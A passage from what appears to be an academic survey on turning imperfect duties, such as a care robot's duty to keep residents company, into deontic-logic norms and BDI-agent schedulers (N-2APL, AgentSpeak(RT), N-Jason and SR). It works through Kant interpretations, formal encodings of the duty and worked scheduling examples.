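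The programmer has the same problem, because H3 needs a number. In *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022) describe a procedure for turning principles such as dignity into rules for a care robot. They involve the people concerned and insist that the step always takes judgement. The programmer has to ask Cora whether she can comfortably go two days without a visit, because logic can't settle that.

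### Five choices, and the dispute over Kant

"Latitude" covers several choices, and an encoding can keep some while removing others:

- **Whether** to help on this occasion. The robot is idle at 15:00 and Cora is alone. May it stay at its charging station?
- **Whom** to help: Ann, Ben or Cora.
- **When** to help: before lunch, or in the evening.
- **How** to help: a card game, a walk, or reading aloud.
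- **How much** to help: the number of visits and their length.

According to Portmore's 2023 chapter, an imperfect duty differs from a perfect one in letting the agent choose to do more or less of the required kind of act. A choice of how to do the act is not enough to make a duty imperfect. Schroeder cites Michael Stocker's objection that someone who owes $500 can pay with a hundred $5 bills or five $100 bills, with a smile or a scowl. Similarly, H1 lets the robot carry Ann's painkiller on a tray or in a cup.

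Scholars dispute how many of these choices Immanuel Kant allowed. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant writes that the duty to promote others' happiness has "a latitude for doing more or less". On the latitudinal interpretation, which Galvin (2025) defends in *Kant on Imperfect Duties*, people may sometimes pass up a chance to help in order to pursue their own interests. On the rigorist interpretation, only another duty can excuse them from helping.

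Kleingeld (2019), in *A Contradiction of the Right Kind*, and Jens Timmermann take the rigorist side. Both rely on a sentence in which Kant says that a wide (imperfect) duty does not permit exceptions, but only permits people "to limit one maxim of duty by another", where a maxim is a principle on which someone acts. In Kleingeld's example, a student studying for exams may put off helping others, because developing one's talents is also a duty, but must stop studying to help an injured hiker. Timmermann allows someone to choose between two equally effective charities, but not to keep the money. On this reading, an agent may choose whom to help and how, but may choose whether to help only when another duty intervenes.

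Galvin replies that Kant's sentence gives one example of how a person can do less without abandoning the principle. If a stronger duty were the only excuse, people would have to follow that duty, so Kant would hardly be giving them a permission. Perfect duties also leave a choice of means, so the rigorist reading makes it hard to see what Kant thought was special about imperfect ones. These are good arguments, and the passages on doing "more or less" favour Galvin, but the word "only" in the disputed sentence is hard to reconcile with reading it as an example.

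Part of this dispute does not apply to the care robot, because the latitudinal reading protects people's freedom to pursue their own happiness and the robot has no private projects to protect. The home could therefore choose the rigorist version and have the robot offer company whenever no other norm requires it to do something else. The main objection would be that residents sometimes want to be left alone. Latitude in H3 is useful because it lets the robot schedule visits around deliveries and the residents' wishes.

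### Four ways to write H3

The home could write H3 in at least four ways:

- **Daily norm**: keep some resident company by midnight. A new obligation starts each morning.
- **Weekly quota**: make at least seven visits between Monday morning and midnight on Sunday.
- **48-hour norm**: no resident goes 48 hours without company. This is a maintenance norm.
- **Goal only**: keep residents company when there is time. This is a low-priority goal without a sanction.

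| | Daily norm | Weekly quota | 48-hour norm | Goal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether | yes, until the day's last chance | yes, for days at a time | only while the resident's 48 hours last | yes |
| Whom | yes | yes | only the order | yes |
| When | within the day | within the week | within 48 hours of the last company | yes |
| How | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| How much | one visit or more, of any length | seven visits or more, of any length | length and extra visits | yes |
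| Neglect it permits | visiting the same resident every day | six empty days; visiting only one resident | visits of two minutes | never visiting anyone |

Three possible weeks show how much the versions differ. In each, every resident had company on the Sunday before, only the robot visits, and it makes its rounds at the same times on each day it visits.

| The robot's visits | Daily norm | Weekly quota | 48-hour norm |
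|---|---|---|---|
| Ann every day, nobody else | passes | passes, with 7 visits | fails for Ben and Cora |
| All three residents on Monday, Wednesday, Friday and Sunday | fails on 3 days | passes, with 12 visits | passes |
| Nobody until Sunday, then 7 visits shared among all three | fails on 6 days | passes | fails for all three |

The goal-only version doesn't determine whether the robot complied in any of these weeks. It also fails Schroeder's test of specification, since nothing counts as doing too little. Without a sanction, company is just one of the robot's options, which it could postpone forever if its afternoons stayed busy.

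The 48-hour norm protects Cora best, but a robot that makes one visit a day cannot comply with it, because three residents who each need a visit every two days need about 1.5 visits a day in total. With a limit of 72 hours, the robot could visit Ann, Ben and Cora in turn, one a day at the same hour, and satisfy both the 72-hour norm and the daily one.

As with H2, the programmer would have to turn the 48-hour norm into achievement norms, in this case a chain of them. In the notation of Hindriks and van Riemsdijk, Cora's part of it is:

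(company for Cora ends, company for Cora begins, 48 hours)

The end of each visit sets the deadline for the next. If the obligation lapses at its deadline, a missed visit sets no new deadline, and the robot would no longer be obliged to visit Cora after a single failure. The obligation must therefore persist after the deadline, or the sanction must trigger a new one. The daily norm can safely lapse at midnight because a new obligation starts each morning, whatever happened the day before.

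The 48-hour norm also changes who can fulfil H3. Unlike the daily norm, which concerns what the robot does, it concerns what the residents have, so a visit from Ann's daughter resets Ann's clock. Schroeder's theory suits this version because it treats helping others as a duty of a group. In one of Schroeder's examples, three musicians owe a friend a painted house, and one falls ill just before the work begins. The other two paint their two thirds and stop, but the friend can still demand the rest from the group. Similarly, if Ann's daughter cancels, the home still owes Ann company, and the robot has to make up for the missed visit.

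A quota has a different weakness. Suppose the robot loses 10 points for missing the quota of seven visits. By Sunday evening it has made five visits and has time for only one more. A sixth visit would not reduce the penalty, so Cora spends the evening alone. The home can solve this by deducting points for each visit short of seven.

The norm should not, however, give a bonus for every visit the robot could have skipped. In one of Portmore's examples, Carlos has promised to visit his grandmother in hospital at least twice in a week, but goes only once, on Tuesday. He could have chosen other days, and it was good that he went. On what Portmore calls the standard account, the visit therefore counts as going beyond the call of duty, even though Carlos broke his promise. On Portmore's alternative, an act that only partly fulfils a duty does not count as going beyond the call of duty. By the same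 reasoning, a bonus for extra company should depend on the week's total number of visits and start with the eighth.

A norm for the minimum and a low-priority goal for the extras work well together. The norm satisfies specification, and the goal gives the robot a reason to do more than it must, as Schroeder's third test requires. The goal needs an upper limit because, as Portmore's 2023 chapter notes, six visits in a week could be too much, and so morally worse than two.

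### The trap in "help Ann or Ben"

Suppose Cora is away and the home tells the robot, "Visit Ann or Ben today." Let a mean "the robot visits Ann" and b mean "the robot visits Ben". The natural formula is O(a ∨ b), with the "or" inside the obligation.

In standard deontic logic this formula leaves the choice open. But that logic also lets anyone add any alternative to an obligation with "or", which leads to Ross's paradox. For example, "the robot must deliver Ann's painkiller" implies "the robot must deliver Ann's painkiller or flush it down the toilet", because delivering the painkiller makes "deliver or flush" true. A robot that flushes the painkiller still violates H1, but it fulfils this second obligation, which nobody gave it.

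Soldà and colleagues avoid the paradox in DeoTEL, their logic of timed norms, by making the obligation of a disjunction equivalent to a disjunction of obligations:

O(a ∨ b) ≡ O a ∨ O b

"You ought to send or burn the letter" now means "either you ought to send it, or you ought to burn it". This is harmless, because the duty to send the letter is enough to make it true.

The price is the robot's free choice. "Visit Ann or Ben" now means that the robot has a duty to visit Ann or a duty to visit Ben, without settling which. A solver for answer set programs responds to such a statement by producing two solutions. If the robot visits only Ben, and the log records that it did not visit Ann, they look like this:

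| | Obligation | What the robot did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution 1 | O a | visited only Ben | violation |
| Solution 2 | O b | visited only Ben | fulfilment |

If a monitor reported a violation only when every solution contained one, it would judge this case correctly. This would not help the robot plan its day, though, because each solution contains an order to visit one particular person.

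Nor can the programmer put the "or" into DeoTEL's achievement norm. The definition of A_δ(l) accepts only a single condition as l.

### One condition and several plans

The remedy is to give the robot's task a name of its own. Let k mean "the robot keeps a resident company", and let c mean "the robot visits Cora". H3 then takes five rules:

□(a → k)

□(b → k)

□(c → k)

□(midnight ∧ ¬k → ∼k)

□(morning → A_midnight(k))

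The first three rules make a visit to any resident count as keeping company. They are a simple form of the "counts as" rules that Soldà and colleagues use to make a quarantine count as a confinement. Under the fourth rule, if there is no evidence of company at midnight, there was none at that moment. DeoTEL needs this rule because it records a violation only when k is definitely false. The fifth rule starts a new obligation each morning.

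If the robot visits Ben at 16:00, k becomes true, O k appears, the robot fulfils it, and the norm ends for the day. If it visits nobody, O k appears at midnight and the robot violates it. O a, O b and O c never follow from O k, so the robot never has a duty to visit a particular person.

In a BDI language, the choice moves to the plan library. With the planning rules of N-2APL, the programmer could write:

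company(D) ← awake(ann) | play_cards(ann) : 40 minutes

company(D) ← awake(ben) | walk_with(ben) : 30 minutes

company(D) ← awake(cora) | read_to(cora) : 20 minutes

The goal includes the date, D, because facts in these programs usually stay true until something removes them. If the goal were just "company", Monday's visit would fulfil the norm for the rest of the year.

All three plans reach the same goal, so the norm leaves open whom the robot visits and how. The scheduler finds a time for the visit. The programmer must still check how the program chooses between plans, because a fixed selection rule can remove the choice that the norm allows. If the program always takes the first applicable plan, the robot plays cards with Ann every day that she is awake. If it always takes the shortest plan, the robot reads to Cora.

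### Formal Kantian ethics

Some researchers have tried to derive duties to help from Kant's principles instead of writing them by hand. Their systems show that a formal definition can easily leave the agent no latitude, or so much that almost nothing remains of the duty.

*A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Lindner and Bentzen, 2018) starts from the rule against treating people merely as means. Its models list the available actions, the consequences and goals of each, and the people whom these benefit or harm. An action treats someone as an end if at least one of its goals benefits that person and none harms them. It is permissible if everyone it treats as a means is also treated as an end.

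This rule alone creates no duty to help. If Alice is drowning and Bob walks on, he is not using her for anything. Lindner and Bentzen therefore add a "meritorious principle", which requires the agent to choose, among the permissible actions, one whose goals benefit the most people. Under this principle, Bob must save Alice. If several actions benefit the same number of people, the agent may choose freely or at random.

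The principle leaves the robot a choice only when actions tie for benefiting the most residents. Suppose that the robot can recharge, sit with Ann, play cards with Ben and Cora, or hold a singalong for all three. The goals of these actions benefit zero, one, two and three residents, so the robot must hold the singalong. If the same options are available half an hour later, it must hold another, because it may not skip an occasion to help. The principle also doesn't take past visits into account, so the robot could pick Ann at every tie.

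The principle allows too little choice in Aid, but it can also allow too much in Rescue. Lindner and Bentzen count the agent among the people whom an action can benefit, but in their drowning example they give Bob no goal for walking on. Suppose that he walks on because he enjoys his walk. Each action now has a goal that benefits one person, Alice if he helps and Bob if he walks on, and the tie leaves Bob free to let Alice drown. Lindner and Bentzen mention a possible second condition, to prevent as many people as possible from being harmed by circumstances, which would decide the case in Alice's favour.

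Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, works with Kant's other well-known test, which asks whether a person can consistently will that everyone act on the same maxim. The resulting logic, FULL, writes a maxim as For(action, purpose). One of its examples is Karli, who decides never to help others in order to have time for leisure. The proof that this is impermissible runs as follows:

1. Everyone wants time for leisure. If everyone with that purpose followed Karli's maxim, nobody would help anybody.
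2. Nobody can stay alive without some help from others. In willing such a world, Karli therefore wills that she is not alive.
3. Willing anything at all requires being alive, so in willing her maxim Karli also wills that she is alive. This is a contradiction.

Olson then derives an obligation:

Obl(For(∃x. Does(karli, help(x)), LeisureTime(karli)))

Here ∃x means "there is some agent x such that", so FULL leaves open whom Karli helps and avoids the problem with "Ann or Ben". It also defines imperfect duties as those that arise when a maxim contradicts something that willing itself requires. These duties oblige a person to help "sometimes, and to some extent".

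Those words appear only in the English explanation. FULL has no numbers or times, so a single act of help satisfies the formula. Portmore's miser, Mr. Scrooge, would satisfy it too, though in 75 years of life he helps only once, by giving the Salvation Army a five-dollar bill he found on the ground. Galvin makes a related point about Kant's argument, which rules out a policy of never helping but does not establish which policy to adopt instead. Olson plans to add quantifiers such as "few" and "most", which would help with this.

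The purpose in the formula is still Karli's leisure, which is also odd, because in FULL acting for a purpose implies that the action brings the purpose about. Read literally, the formula requires Karli to help someone as a means to her own leisure. The definition of imperfect duties adds that she must adopt the end that her maxim contradicted. In the proof that end is her own survival, but Kant meant the happiness of others.

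Sorting duties by the type of contradiction brings a more serious risk. As Kleingeld explains, the maxim of killing people for convenience seems to produce only the type of contradiction that marks imperfect duties. If a programmer supplied only the background facts for that contradiction, FULL's definition would give a duty to refrain from such killing only "sometimes, and to some extent". Olson's murder example avoids this result by including the fact that murdering a rival secures a job only if nobody murders you. FULL can therefore identify an imperfect duty from suitable background facts, but it cannot express one precisely enough for H3.

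### A duty to hold an end

Portmore's 2023 chapter follows Kant in treating an imperfect duty as a duty to have an end, such as helping those in need. Having an end means having certain attitudes, including plans and policies. This duty gives rise to a duty to act, which requires a person to take enough of the favourable opportunities to help. Every version of H3 captures at most this derived duty, because the home checks the norm against a log of visits, and so the norm concerns only what the robot does.

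Two robots with identical logs could visit residents for different reasons, one because its program has the goal that nobody is lonely and the other because a counter has to reach seven. All four versions of H3 treat them alike. Their behaviour would differ if the home started to count standing silently in a resident's doorway as company, because only the second robot would have a reason to switch to that.

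Conversely, if all three residents spend a week in hospital, the daily norm wrongly counts seven violations by a robot that was ready to visit them every day. Schroeder sees it as a strength of theories about maxims and dispositions that they let a very poor person fulfil the duty of charity by being prepared to give. But these theories still need an account of when a charitable person would act, which raises the question of how much is enough again.

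A BDI program gives better evidence of the robot's ends than a log does, because its goals are explicit. An inspector with access to the code could check that the robot has the standing goal "no resident is lonely" and plans for pursuing it. But the goal might have such a low priority that the robot never acts on it. For Portmore, someone with ordinary means and opportunities who did almost nothing for others would show that they had not really adopted others' happiness as an end. To find out whether the goal affects the robot's behavior, the home would have to simulate many different days and see what the robot does when Cora is alone and it has time to spare.

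## Choosing when to help and which plan to use

H3 does not specify when the robot visits someone, whom it visits or what they do together. In N-2APL, the scheduler sets the time of the visit and can rule out some of the plans. It compares a visit with the robot's other tasks, using each plan's duration, deadline and priority. In the examples below, a higher number means a higher priority.

### Sets of plans that fit together

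The robot can carry a painkiller while it waits for a nurse to answer a message, but not while it walks with Ben. Alechina and colleagues therefore let the programmer mark a plan as atomic, so that no other atomic plan may run alongside it. Non-atomic plans can run alongside any plan. For the care robot, any plan that needs the wheels or the arm should be atomic.

A set of plans is feasible if it passes three tests:

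1. Every plan π can finish by its deadline: ne(π) + et(π) − ex(π) ≤ dl(π). Here ne(π) is the time at which the plan next runs, et(π) is its full duration, ex(π) is the time it has already run, and dl(π) is its deadline.
2. No two atomic plans overlap.
3. If an atomic plan is already running, the other atomic plans in the set wait until it has finished.

Many sets pass these tests, including the empty set, so the robot also needs a standard for choosing among them. Let Π be the set of candidate plans, Δ the set of prohibitions, and pr the priority. A set Γ ⊆ Π is *preference-maximal* if Γ is feasible and at least one of the following holds for every plan π that is in Π but not in Γ:

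- {π} is infeasible.
- There is a set Γ′ ⊆ Γ such that pr(γ) ≥ pr(π) for every γ ∈ Γ′, and Γ′ ∪ {π} is infeasible.
- There is a prohibition p ∈ Δ ∩ effects(π) such that pr(p) ≥ pr(π).

The robot may leave out a plan only if it could not finish the plan in time even if it did nothing else, if the plan clashes with chosen plans that matter at least as much, or if the plan violates a prohibition that matters at least as much.

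### A busy afternoon, minute by minute

The scheduler builds such a set as follows:

1. It takes the candidate plans in descending order of priority.
2. If a plan is non-atomic, the scheduler checks whether the plan can meet its deadline by starting now. If so, the plan starts now.
3. If a plan is atomic, the scheduler inserts it among the atomic plans it has already accepted, with the earliest deadline first. It keeps the new plan only if all of them still meet their deadlines.

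It also leaves out any plan that violates a higher-ranked prohibition. The robot therefore uses priority to choose which plans to keep and deadlines to decide the order in which to execute them.

Suppose a delivery driver has left boxes in the hallway, and the home allows 30 minutes for clearing them. The robot has four plans at minute 0.

| Plan | Duration | Deadline | Priority | Atomic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
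| Bring Ann's medicine | 10 | 20 | 9 | yes |
| Clear the hallway | 15 | 30 | 6 | yes |
| Message a nurse | 5 | 10 | 4 | no |
| Keep company (a walk with Ben) | 30 | 60 | 3 | yes |

The scheduler schedules Ann's medicine first, from minute 0 to 10. The hallway has a later deadline, so it comes next, from 10 to 25. The message is non-atomic and runs from 0 to 5, during Ann's delivery. The walk runs from 25 to 55 and meets its deadline of 60. If its deadline were 50, the robot would drop it.

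The robot now also has to deliver Ben's medicine, which has a duration of 10, a deadline of 15 and a priority of 8. Ben asked for it five minutes ago, but his request has only just reached the robot. The scheduler still considers Ann first, but it puts Ben's delivery before hers because his deadline is earlier. Ann gets her medicine at minute 20, exactly on time. The hallway would now take from minute 20 to 35 and miss its deadline, so the robot drops it. The walk fits from 20 to 50.

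| Plan | Priority | Without Ben's request | With Ben's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's medicine | 9 | 0–10 | 10–20 |
| Ben's medicine | 8 | none | 0–10 |
| Clear the hallway | 6 | 10–25 | dropped |
| Message a nurse | 4 | 0–5 | 0–5 |
| Walk with Ben | 3 | 25–55 | 20–50 |

The robot keeps the walk and drops the hallway, although the hallway has twice the priority number. At minute 20, the hallway needs 15 minutes and has only 10 left, while the walk needs 30 and has 40. Flexibility about when to help can protect a low-ranked norm because the scheduler can fit the task into whatever time the urgent jobs leave free.

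Whether Ben gets his walk may also depend on accidents of scheduling. With a deadline of 50, the walk did not fit before his request, but it does fit afterwards, because the request displaces the hallway job and leaves the robot with less to do overall.

When the robot can choose how to help, the scheduler has another option if one plan doesn't fit. Of the three plans for keeping company, reading to Cora takes only 20 minutes. If the walk would end five minutes after a deadline of minute 50, the robot can still read to her from minute 25 to minute 45. N-2APL adopts a plan only if it belongs to a preference-maximal set together with some of the agent's existing plans, so the robot can reject the walk and adopt the reading.

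Plans that are already running are harder to handle. Suppose the robot starts a 30-minute walk with Ben at minute 20, and at minute 35 Cora asks for her medicine, which takes 10 minutes to deliver and is due by minute 55. If the robot finishes the walk first, she gets the medicine five minutes late. Pausing the walk to deliver the medicine would let the robot finish both by minute 60, but the third test rules out pausing one atomic plan for another. The robot therefore abandons the walk, and after delivering the medicine it doesn't have time for a new 30-minute walk before minute 60.

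The algorithm as printed does not always apply the third test. Suppose Ben's request for medicine arrives at minute 2, while the robot is fetching Ann's. Under the definition, Ann's delivery must continue until minute 10 and Ben's would end at 20, so the robot has to drop Ben's delivery. The algorithm instead interrupts Ann's delivery, serves Ben from 2 to 12, and finishes Ann's from 12 to 20. This is better for Ben, but a programmer who made deliveries atomic to avoid mixing up two residents' tablets would have to add the missing check.

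### Why the scheduler settles for less than the best

Alechina and colleagues call a feasible set of plans optimal if it contains as many of the high-priority plans as possible or, when priorities are numbers that can be added, if it has the highest total priority. Finding an optimal set is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every case in a time that grows polynomially with the number of plans. When all plans share one deadline, the task is the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable items that fit in a bag of limited size. The deadline is the size of the bag, durations are the sizes of the items, and priorities are their values.

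A preference-maximal set is much easier to find. The scheduler is greedy, meaning that it considers each plan once and never reverses a choice, so its running time grows with the square of the number of plans.

Greedy scheduling can complete fewer jobs than possible. Suppose that washing the kitchen floor takes 30 minutes, watering the plants and folding the laundry take 15 each, and all three have the same priority and are due in 30 minutes. The robot does one job if the scheduler considers the floor first, but two if it considers the floor last. Both results are preference-maximal, but only the second is optimal.

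The same issue arises in AgentSpeak(RT), an earlier language with a similar scheduler. In *Agent programming with priorities and deadlines*, Vikhorev, Alechina and Logan (2011) note that only one acceptable set remains if every task has a different priority. This makes the robot predictable, but the programmer must still choose the priorities carefully. If the floor ranks just above the plants and the laundry, the robot always does one job instead of two.

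The quadratic running time also depends on restrictions in the language, such as the lack of prohibitions that end at a clock time. Suppose the robot may not vacuum until minute 5, while Cora naps. Vacuuming takes 10 minutes and must be finished by minute 15, and another 10-minute job must be finished by minute 30. If the robot starts the other job at once, it will finish vacuuming at minute 20, which is too late. To meet both deadlines, it must wait until minute 5, vacuum, and then do the other job. Such a prohibition gives some plans an earliest starting time, which makes scheduling intractable again. Unless P = NP, there is also no fast method for getting as close to the best schedule as the programmer likes.

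A plan must also be either entirely atomic or not atomic at all. Doing the laundry means loading the machine, waiting 40 minutes and unloading it. Only the loading and unloading need the arm, but if the whole plan is atomic, the robot can't use its arm or wheels for anything else during the wait. If plans could have atomic parts, the unloading would have an earliest starting time, which would bring back the hard scheduling problem. The programmer could split the laundry into two goals and create the unloading goal when the machine stops, but then the scheduler would not reserve time for unloading and might already have assigned that time to Ben.

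Alechina and colleagues also prove that if atomic plans cannot run alongside non-atomic ones, or if physical actions in different plans cannot run in parallel, then either scheduling becomes intractable or the agent loses its guarantee of a preference-maximal set. When physical actions cannot run in parallel, the time a plan takes depends on what else the agent is doing. If two plans both need the robot's arm and the programmer forgets to mark them as atomic, the scheduler will start them together and its time estimates for both will be wrong.

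### If durations vary or ranks are not strict

The guarantee depends on a strict ranking, in which one higher-ranked goal matters more than any number of lower-ranked ones. Suppose Ann's medicine takes 20 minutes to fetch, while Ben's and Cora's take 10 minutes each. All three are due in 20 minutes, with priorities of 9, 8 and 8. The robot fetches Ann's first, so Ben's and Cora's are late. If the home would rather serve two residents on time than one, the scheduler has to add up priorities, which makes scheduling a knapsack problem again.

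The other main assumption is that the agent knows in advance how long each plan takes. Vikhorev and colleagues relax it in AgentSpeak(RT) by letting the developer choose a confidence level α. The scheduler then uses et(π, α), the time within which plan π finishes with probability α. With α = 1, the agent takes on only tasks that are certain to finish on time.

Higher confidence requires longer time estimates, which can change which tasks the robot accepts. Suppose a delivery takes 10 minutes on most days, but the home must allow 14 to reach 95% confidence. On the busy afternoon, Ann's and Ben's deliveries would together take 28 minutes, so the scheduler keeps Ann's and drops Ben's. The robot can then clear the hallway from minute 14 to minute 29 and do the walk from minute 29 to minute 59. With the longer estimates, Ben doesn't get his medicine but regains a clear hallway.

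Vikhorev and colleagues prove that a task finishes on time with probability α if no new events disturb the schedule. The proof relies on dropping any task that exceeds its estimated time, so that it cannot delay later tasks. A robot that follows this rule could give up on Ann's delivery at minute 14, outside her door, with six minutes left before the deadline. Vikhorev and colleagues also mention a gentler rule, which lowers an overdue task's priority to 0 and continues it only if there is spare time. For medicine, the home should probably use neither rule and instead let the robot finish a delivery that is nearly done.

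### How a visit can wait for ever

In N-2APL, a goal without a deadline gets a deadline of infinity, so the scheduler never drops a visit of this kind for lack of time. But atomic plans run in order of deadline, so every plan with a finite deadline runs before the visit. Raising the visit's priority does not help, because priority only affects which plans the robot keeps in its schedule. If the robot always has another delivery to make, the visit stays at the end of the schedule forever.

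A daily deadline makes endless postponement a violation that the home can detect, but it does not guarantee a visit. Suppose a delivery request comes in every 15 minutes, and each delivery takes 10 minutes and is due within 20. The robot is free a third of the time. It finishes a delivery at minute 10 and sets off on a walk with Ben. At minute 15 the next request arrives, due by minute 35. The walk would last until minute 40, so the robot leaves Ben and makes the delivery. It sets off with him again at minute 25 and leaves at minute 30 for another delivery. This could go on all day, and the next morning the scheduler would treat H3 as if the visit had taken place.

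AgentSpeak(RT) can pause a task and resume it later, so it would complete the walk in six five-minute pieces, which few people would consider keeping someone company. A shorter visit is better. A 15-minute chat fits from minute 10 to 25, and the waiting delivery then arrives at 35, just in time. If the home requires half an hour, it rules out the shorter plan that would have made the visit possible.

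The home could also give a missed visit higher priority the next day. N-2APL assumes that the order of priorities is stable, so a pending visit cannot rise in rank. But the organisation can issue a second norm, with a heavier sanction, for any resident who had no company the day before. On a day with a delivery every 15 minutes, this norm would help only if it outranked some of the deliveries. If the home does not want that, a person has to make the visit.

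Vikhorev and colleagues offer a way to estimate the risk before the robot starts work. The probability that the agent completes a task of priority j is

E_j = F_j × (1 − U_j) × α

F_j is the probability that the task fits into the schedule when it arrives, and U_j is the probability that more important tasks later push it out. Both depend on how often tasks of each priority arrive, how long they take, and how much time the agent has for them. If 70% of visits fit, later requests push out 20% of those, and α is 0.9, then E_j = 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 50%. A robot with one chance a day would miss H3 on about half of days. The developer can improve the odds by reducing the number of more important requests, shortening the plans or allowing more time for them.

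The formula is useful as a checklist, but the published method for calculating F_j and U_j overstates both because it combines overlapping cases, such as "at most one delivery arrives" and "at most two deliveries arrive", as if they were independent. Simulating a few hundred days with realistic requests would give the home a more reliable figure.

### Norms that arrive after the programmer has finished

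So far the programmer has known every norm in advance. Lee, Padget and colleagues (2014), in *N-Jason*, extend the Jason platform so that an agent can also follow norms that its programmer never saw. Suppose that the home's system reacts to a heatwave by sending the robot a new obligation:

obl(offer_water(cora), 40, 7)

The terms are the required event, the deadline and the priority. No plan in the robot's library responds to this obligation, but there is a plan for offer_water(R), which the robot uses at mealtimes. N-Jason deals with the obligation in three steps:

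1. **Event reconsideration.** The interpreter takes offer_water(cora) out of the obligation and looks for plans that respond to it as an ordinary goal. If it finds one, it accepts the obligation as an event.
2. **Option reconsideration.** It selects a plan whose context condition is true, for instance that Cora is awake.
3. **Intention scheduling.** It tries to fit the plan into the schedule, using the obligation's deadline and priority in place of the plan's own.

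The match depends on the wording. If the obligation named hydrate(cora) instead, the robot would ignore it, even though it can bring a glass of water. N-Jason also handles only norms about events, and Lee and colleagues leave norms about states to future work. A new norm could require the robot to clear the hallway once, but not to keep it clear.

N-Jason keeps an intention that comes from a norm separate from one that comes from an ordinary goal, even if both use the same plan. This lets the scheduler compare the two, but it also means the robot could deliver the same medicine twice. If Ann asks the robot for a painkiller and the home's system also sends an obligation to bring her one, the robot has two intentions to deliver it. The delivery plan should check, just before handing over the tablet, that she has not already had one.

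The scheduler differs from N-2APL's because Jason carries out one plan step at a time, so even a message needs its own time slot. Without Ben's request, everything still fits: the message from 0 to 5, Ann's medicine from 5 to 15, the hallway from 15 to 30 and the walk from 30 to 60. With Ben's request, the five-minute message would make Ann's medicine late, so the robot drops both the message and the hallway.

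Lee and colleagues illustrate the system with a robot that serves beer in a pub. At time 100 it has three orders, each taking 10 units of time. Two are due at 130 and one at 115. All three fit by the paper's own test, since the robot can serve the urgent order by 110 and the others by 120 and 130, but Lee and colleagues write that the order due at 115 is infeasible and that the robot drops it. While the robot is serving, a fire alarm creates an obligation, with a priority of 100, to be at the exit by 115. The robot already has a plan for moving to any location, so it can obey. The remaining beer order stays in the schedule, though, and nothing in the example stops the robot from going back into the building to deliver it, because the scheduler checks whether there is time for a goal but not whether the goal still makes sense.

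Lee and colleagues built a prototype but left its evaluation to future work, so N-Jason has no test results comparable to those for later schedulers. They also acknowledge that the interpreter fixes the strategy for complying with norms, whereas N-2APL lets the programmer design it. The advantage is that an existing Jason agent can follow some norms without new code. This is convenient for offering water, but the home should restrict who can send the robot obligations, since a sender also sets their priority.

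### Later schedulers, and maintenance goals

*Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017) observes that N-2APL schedules whole plans one after another, without interleaving their steps. On the busy afternoon, the robot therefore makes two trips to the medicine cabinet, one for Ben and one for Ann. If a single trip for both took 13 minutes, the robot could deliver both medicines on time, then do the hallway from minute 13 to 28 and the walk from minute 28 to 58, without having to drop any task.

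*Intention Selection with Deadlines* (Yao, Logan and Thangarajah) presents SR, a scheduler that looks for such savings. SR chooses each step by Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many random ways of interleaving the remaining steps and picks the most promising next step. Each goal has a preferred time as well as a final deadline, and finishing between the two still has value. This suits H1, which should persist after its deadline, better than N-2APL's hard deadlines do.

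They compared SR with AgentSpeak(RT) on 50 sets of 10 goals. Each goal was to collect two blocks and stack them at a given place, which took 3,300 time units on average. The agent started with three goals and received another every 1,650 units, so it usually had to work on several at once.

| Time allowed per goal | Goals achieved by SR | Goals achieved by AgentSpeak(RT) |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 10 | 10 |
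| 15,000 | 10 | 6.96 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 5.38 |
| 7,500 | 9.34 | 5.04 |

The gap is large, but a scheduler that interleaves steps has an advantage when an agent can collect blocks in any order. Yao and colleagues did not test N-2APL, which can run some plans in parallel. SR also maximises the number of goals achieved, without ranking them. On the busy afternoon, the robot could complete only three of its four atomic plans if combining trips saved no time. Dropping Ann's medicine would then score the same as dropping the hallway, because the robot would achieve three goals either way.

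None of these schedulers handles H2 directly, but two later ones cover maintenance goals. *Intention Progression with Maintenance Goals* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) defines such a goal by a name, a condition, a set of plans for restoring the condition, and a time at which the agent drops the goal. For H2, these would be "hallway", clear(hallway), the plans for moving frames and trolleys, and 22:00. Such goals can be reactive or proactive, much like the restorative and preventive goals of Telang and colleagues. Like SR, the scheduler simulates possible sequences of steps, and it can fit a recovery plan between the steps of other plans.

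They tested it on a simulated Mars rover with 1 to 15 places to visit and a battery that lasts 40 moves per charge. Every method reached all the places, so the comparison is about battery use. The new scheduler used less power than an older method that decided separately when to recharge, and proactive goals used less than reactive ones. These results apply better to the care robot's battery than to the hallway, where Ben's frame remains unpredictable.

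*Intention Progression with Temporally Extended Goals* (2024) allows goals that combine reaching one state with preserving another, such as "reach Ann's room without blocking the hallway". The agent tracks each goal with a small state machine that adds points for success and deducts them when a condition is broken. An infinite deduction makes the condition a hard constraint, and a finite one makes it a preference. For H2, the programmer could choose a finite deduction and have the machine reset once the hallway is clear, so that the robot still has a reason to keep it clear after a first failure.

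In tests with another simulated rover, which had to avoid holes and keep its battery from running out, the agent completed every experiment when it had 8 to 11 to do. With 15, it completed 14.5 on average, though some of the random maps may have had no complete solution. Choosing the next plan for 15 goals took about 50 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a care robot.

Both systems schedule goals rather than norms, so the programmer has to translate each sanction into points or a recovery plan. The 2024 system adds up points, so several minor successes can outweigh one late painkiller unless the programmer sets the values far enough apart. Neither system has the clock deadlines for achievement goals that H1 needs. *Real-Time BDI Agents* (2022) describes an architecture that builds deadlines, limits on computing capacity and periodic tasks into the reasoning cycle. Periodic tasks would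 suit H3, since a visit is due every day whether or not anyone asks for one.

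## Planning ahead with both kinds of norm

Suppose Ann asks for a painkiller at 20:00, so H1 requires the robot to bring it by 20:20. The nurse has left the packet on the bathroom shelf, and Cora has just got into the bath, where she usually stays until 20:30. A spare packet is in the storeroom, behind a stack of folding chairs. To reach it, the robot would have to put the chairs in the hallway, which H2 requires it to keep clear until 22:00.

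A library of stored plans is little help here. It may contain one plan for fetching things from the storeroom and another for moving chairs, both applicable at 20:00, but neither an ordinary BDI interpreter nor a scheduler works out whether the hallway will be clear at 20:10. To comply with H1, the robot needs to predict one good state, in which Ann has her painkiller, whereas H2 requires it to predict every state along the way, including those in the middle of a plan. ν-BDI simulates the steps of its plans, but it can choose only among plans the programmer has already written.

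### What a plan costs

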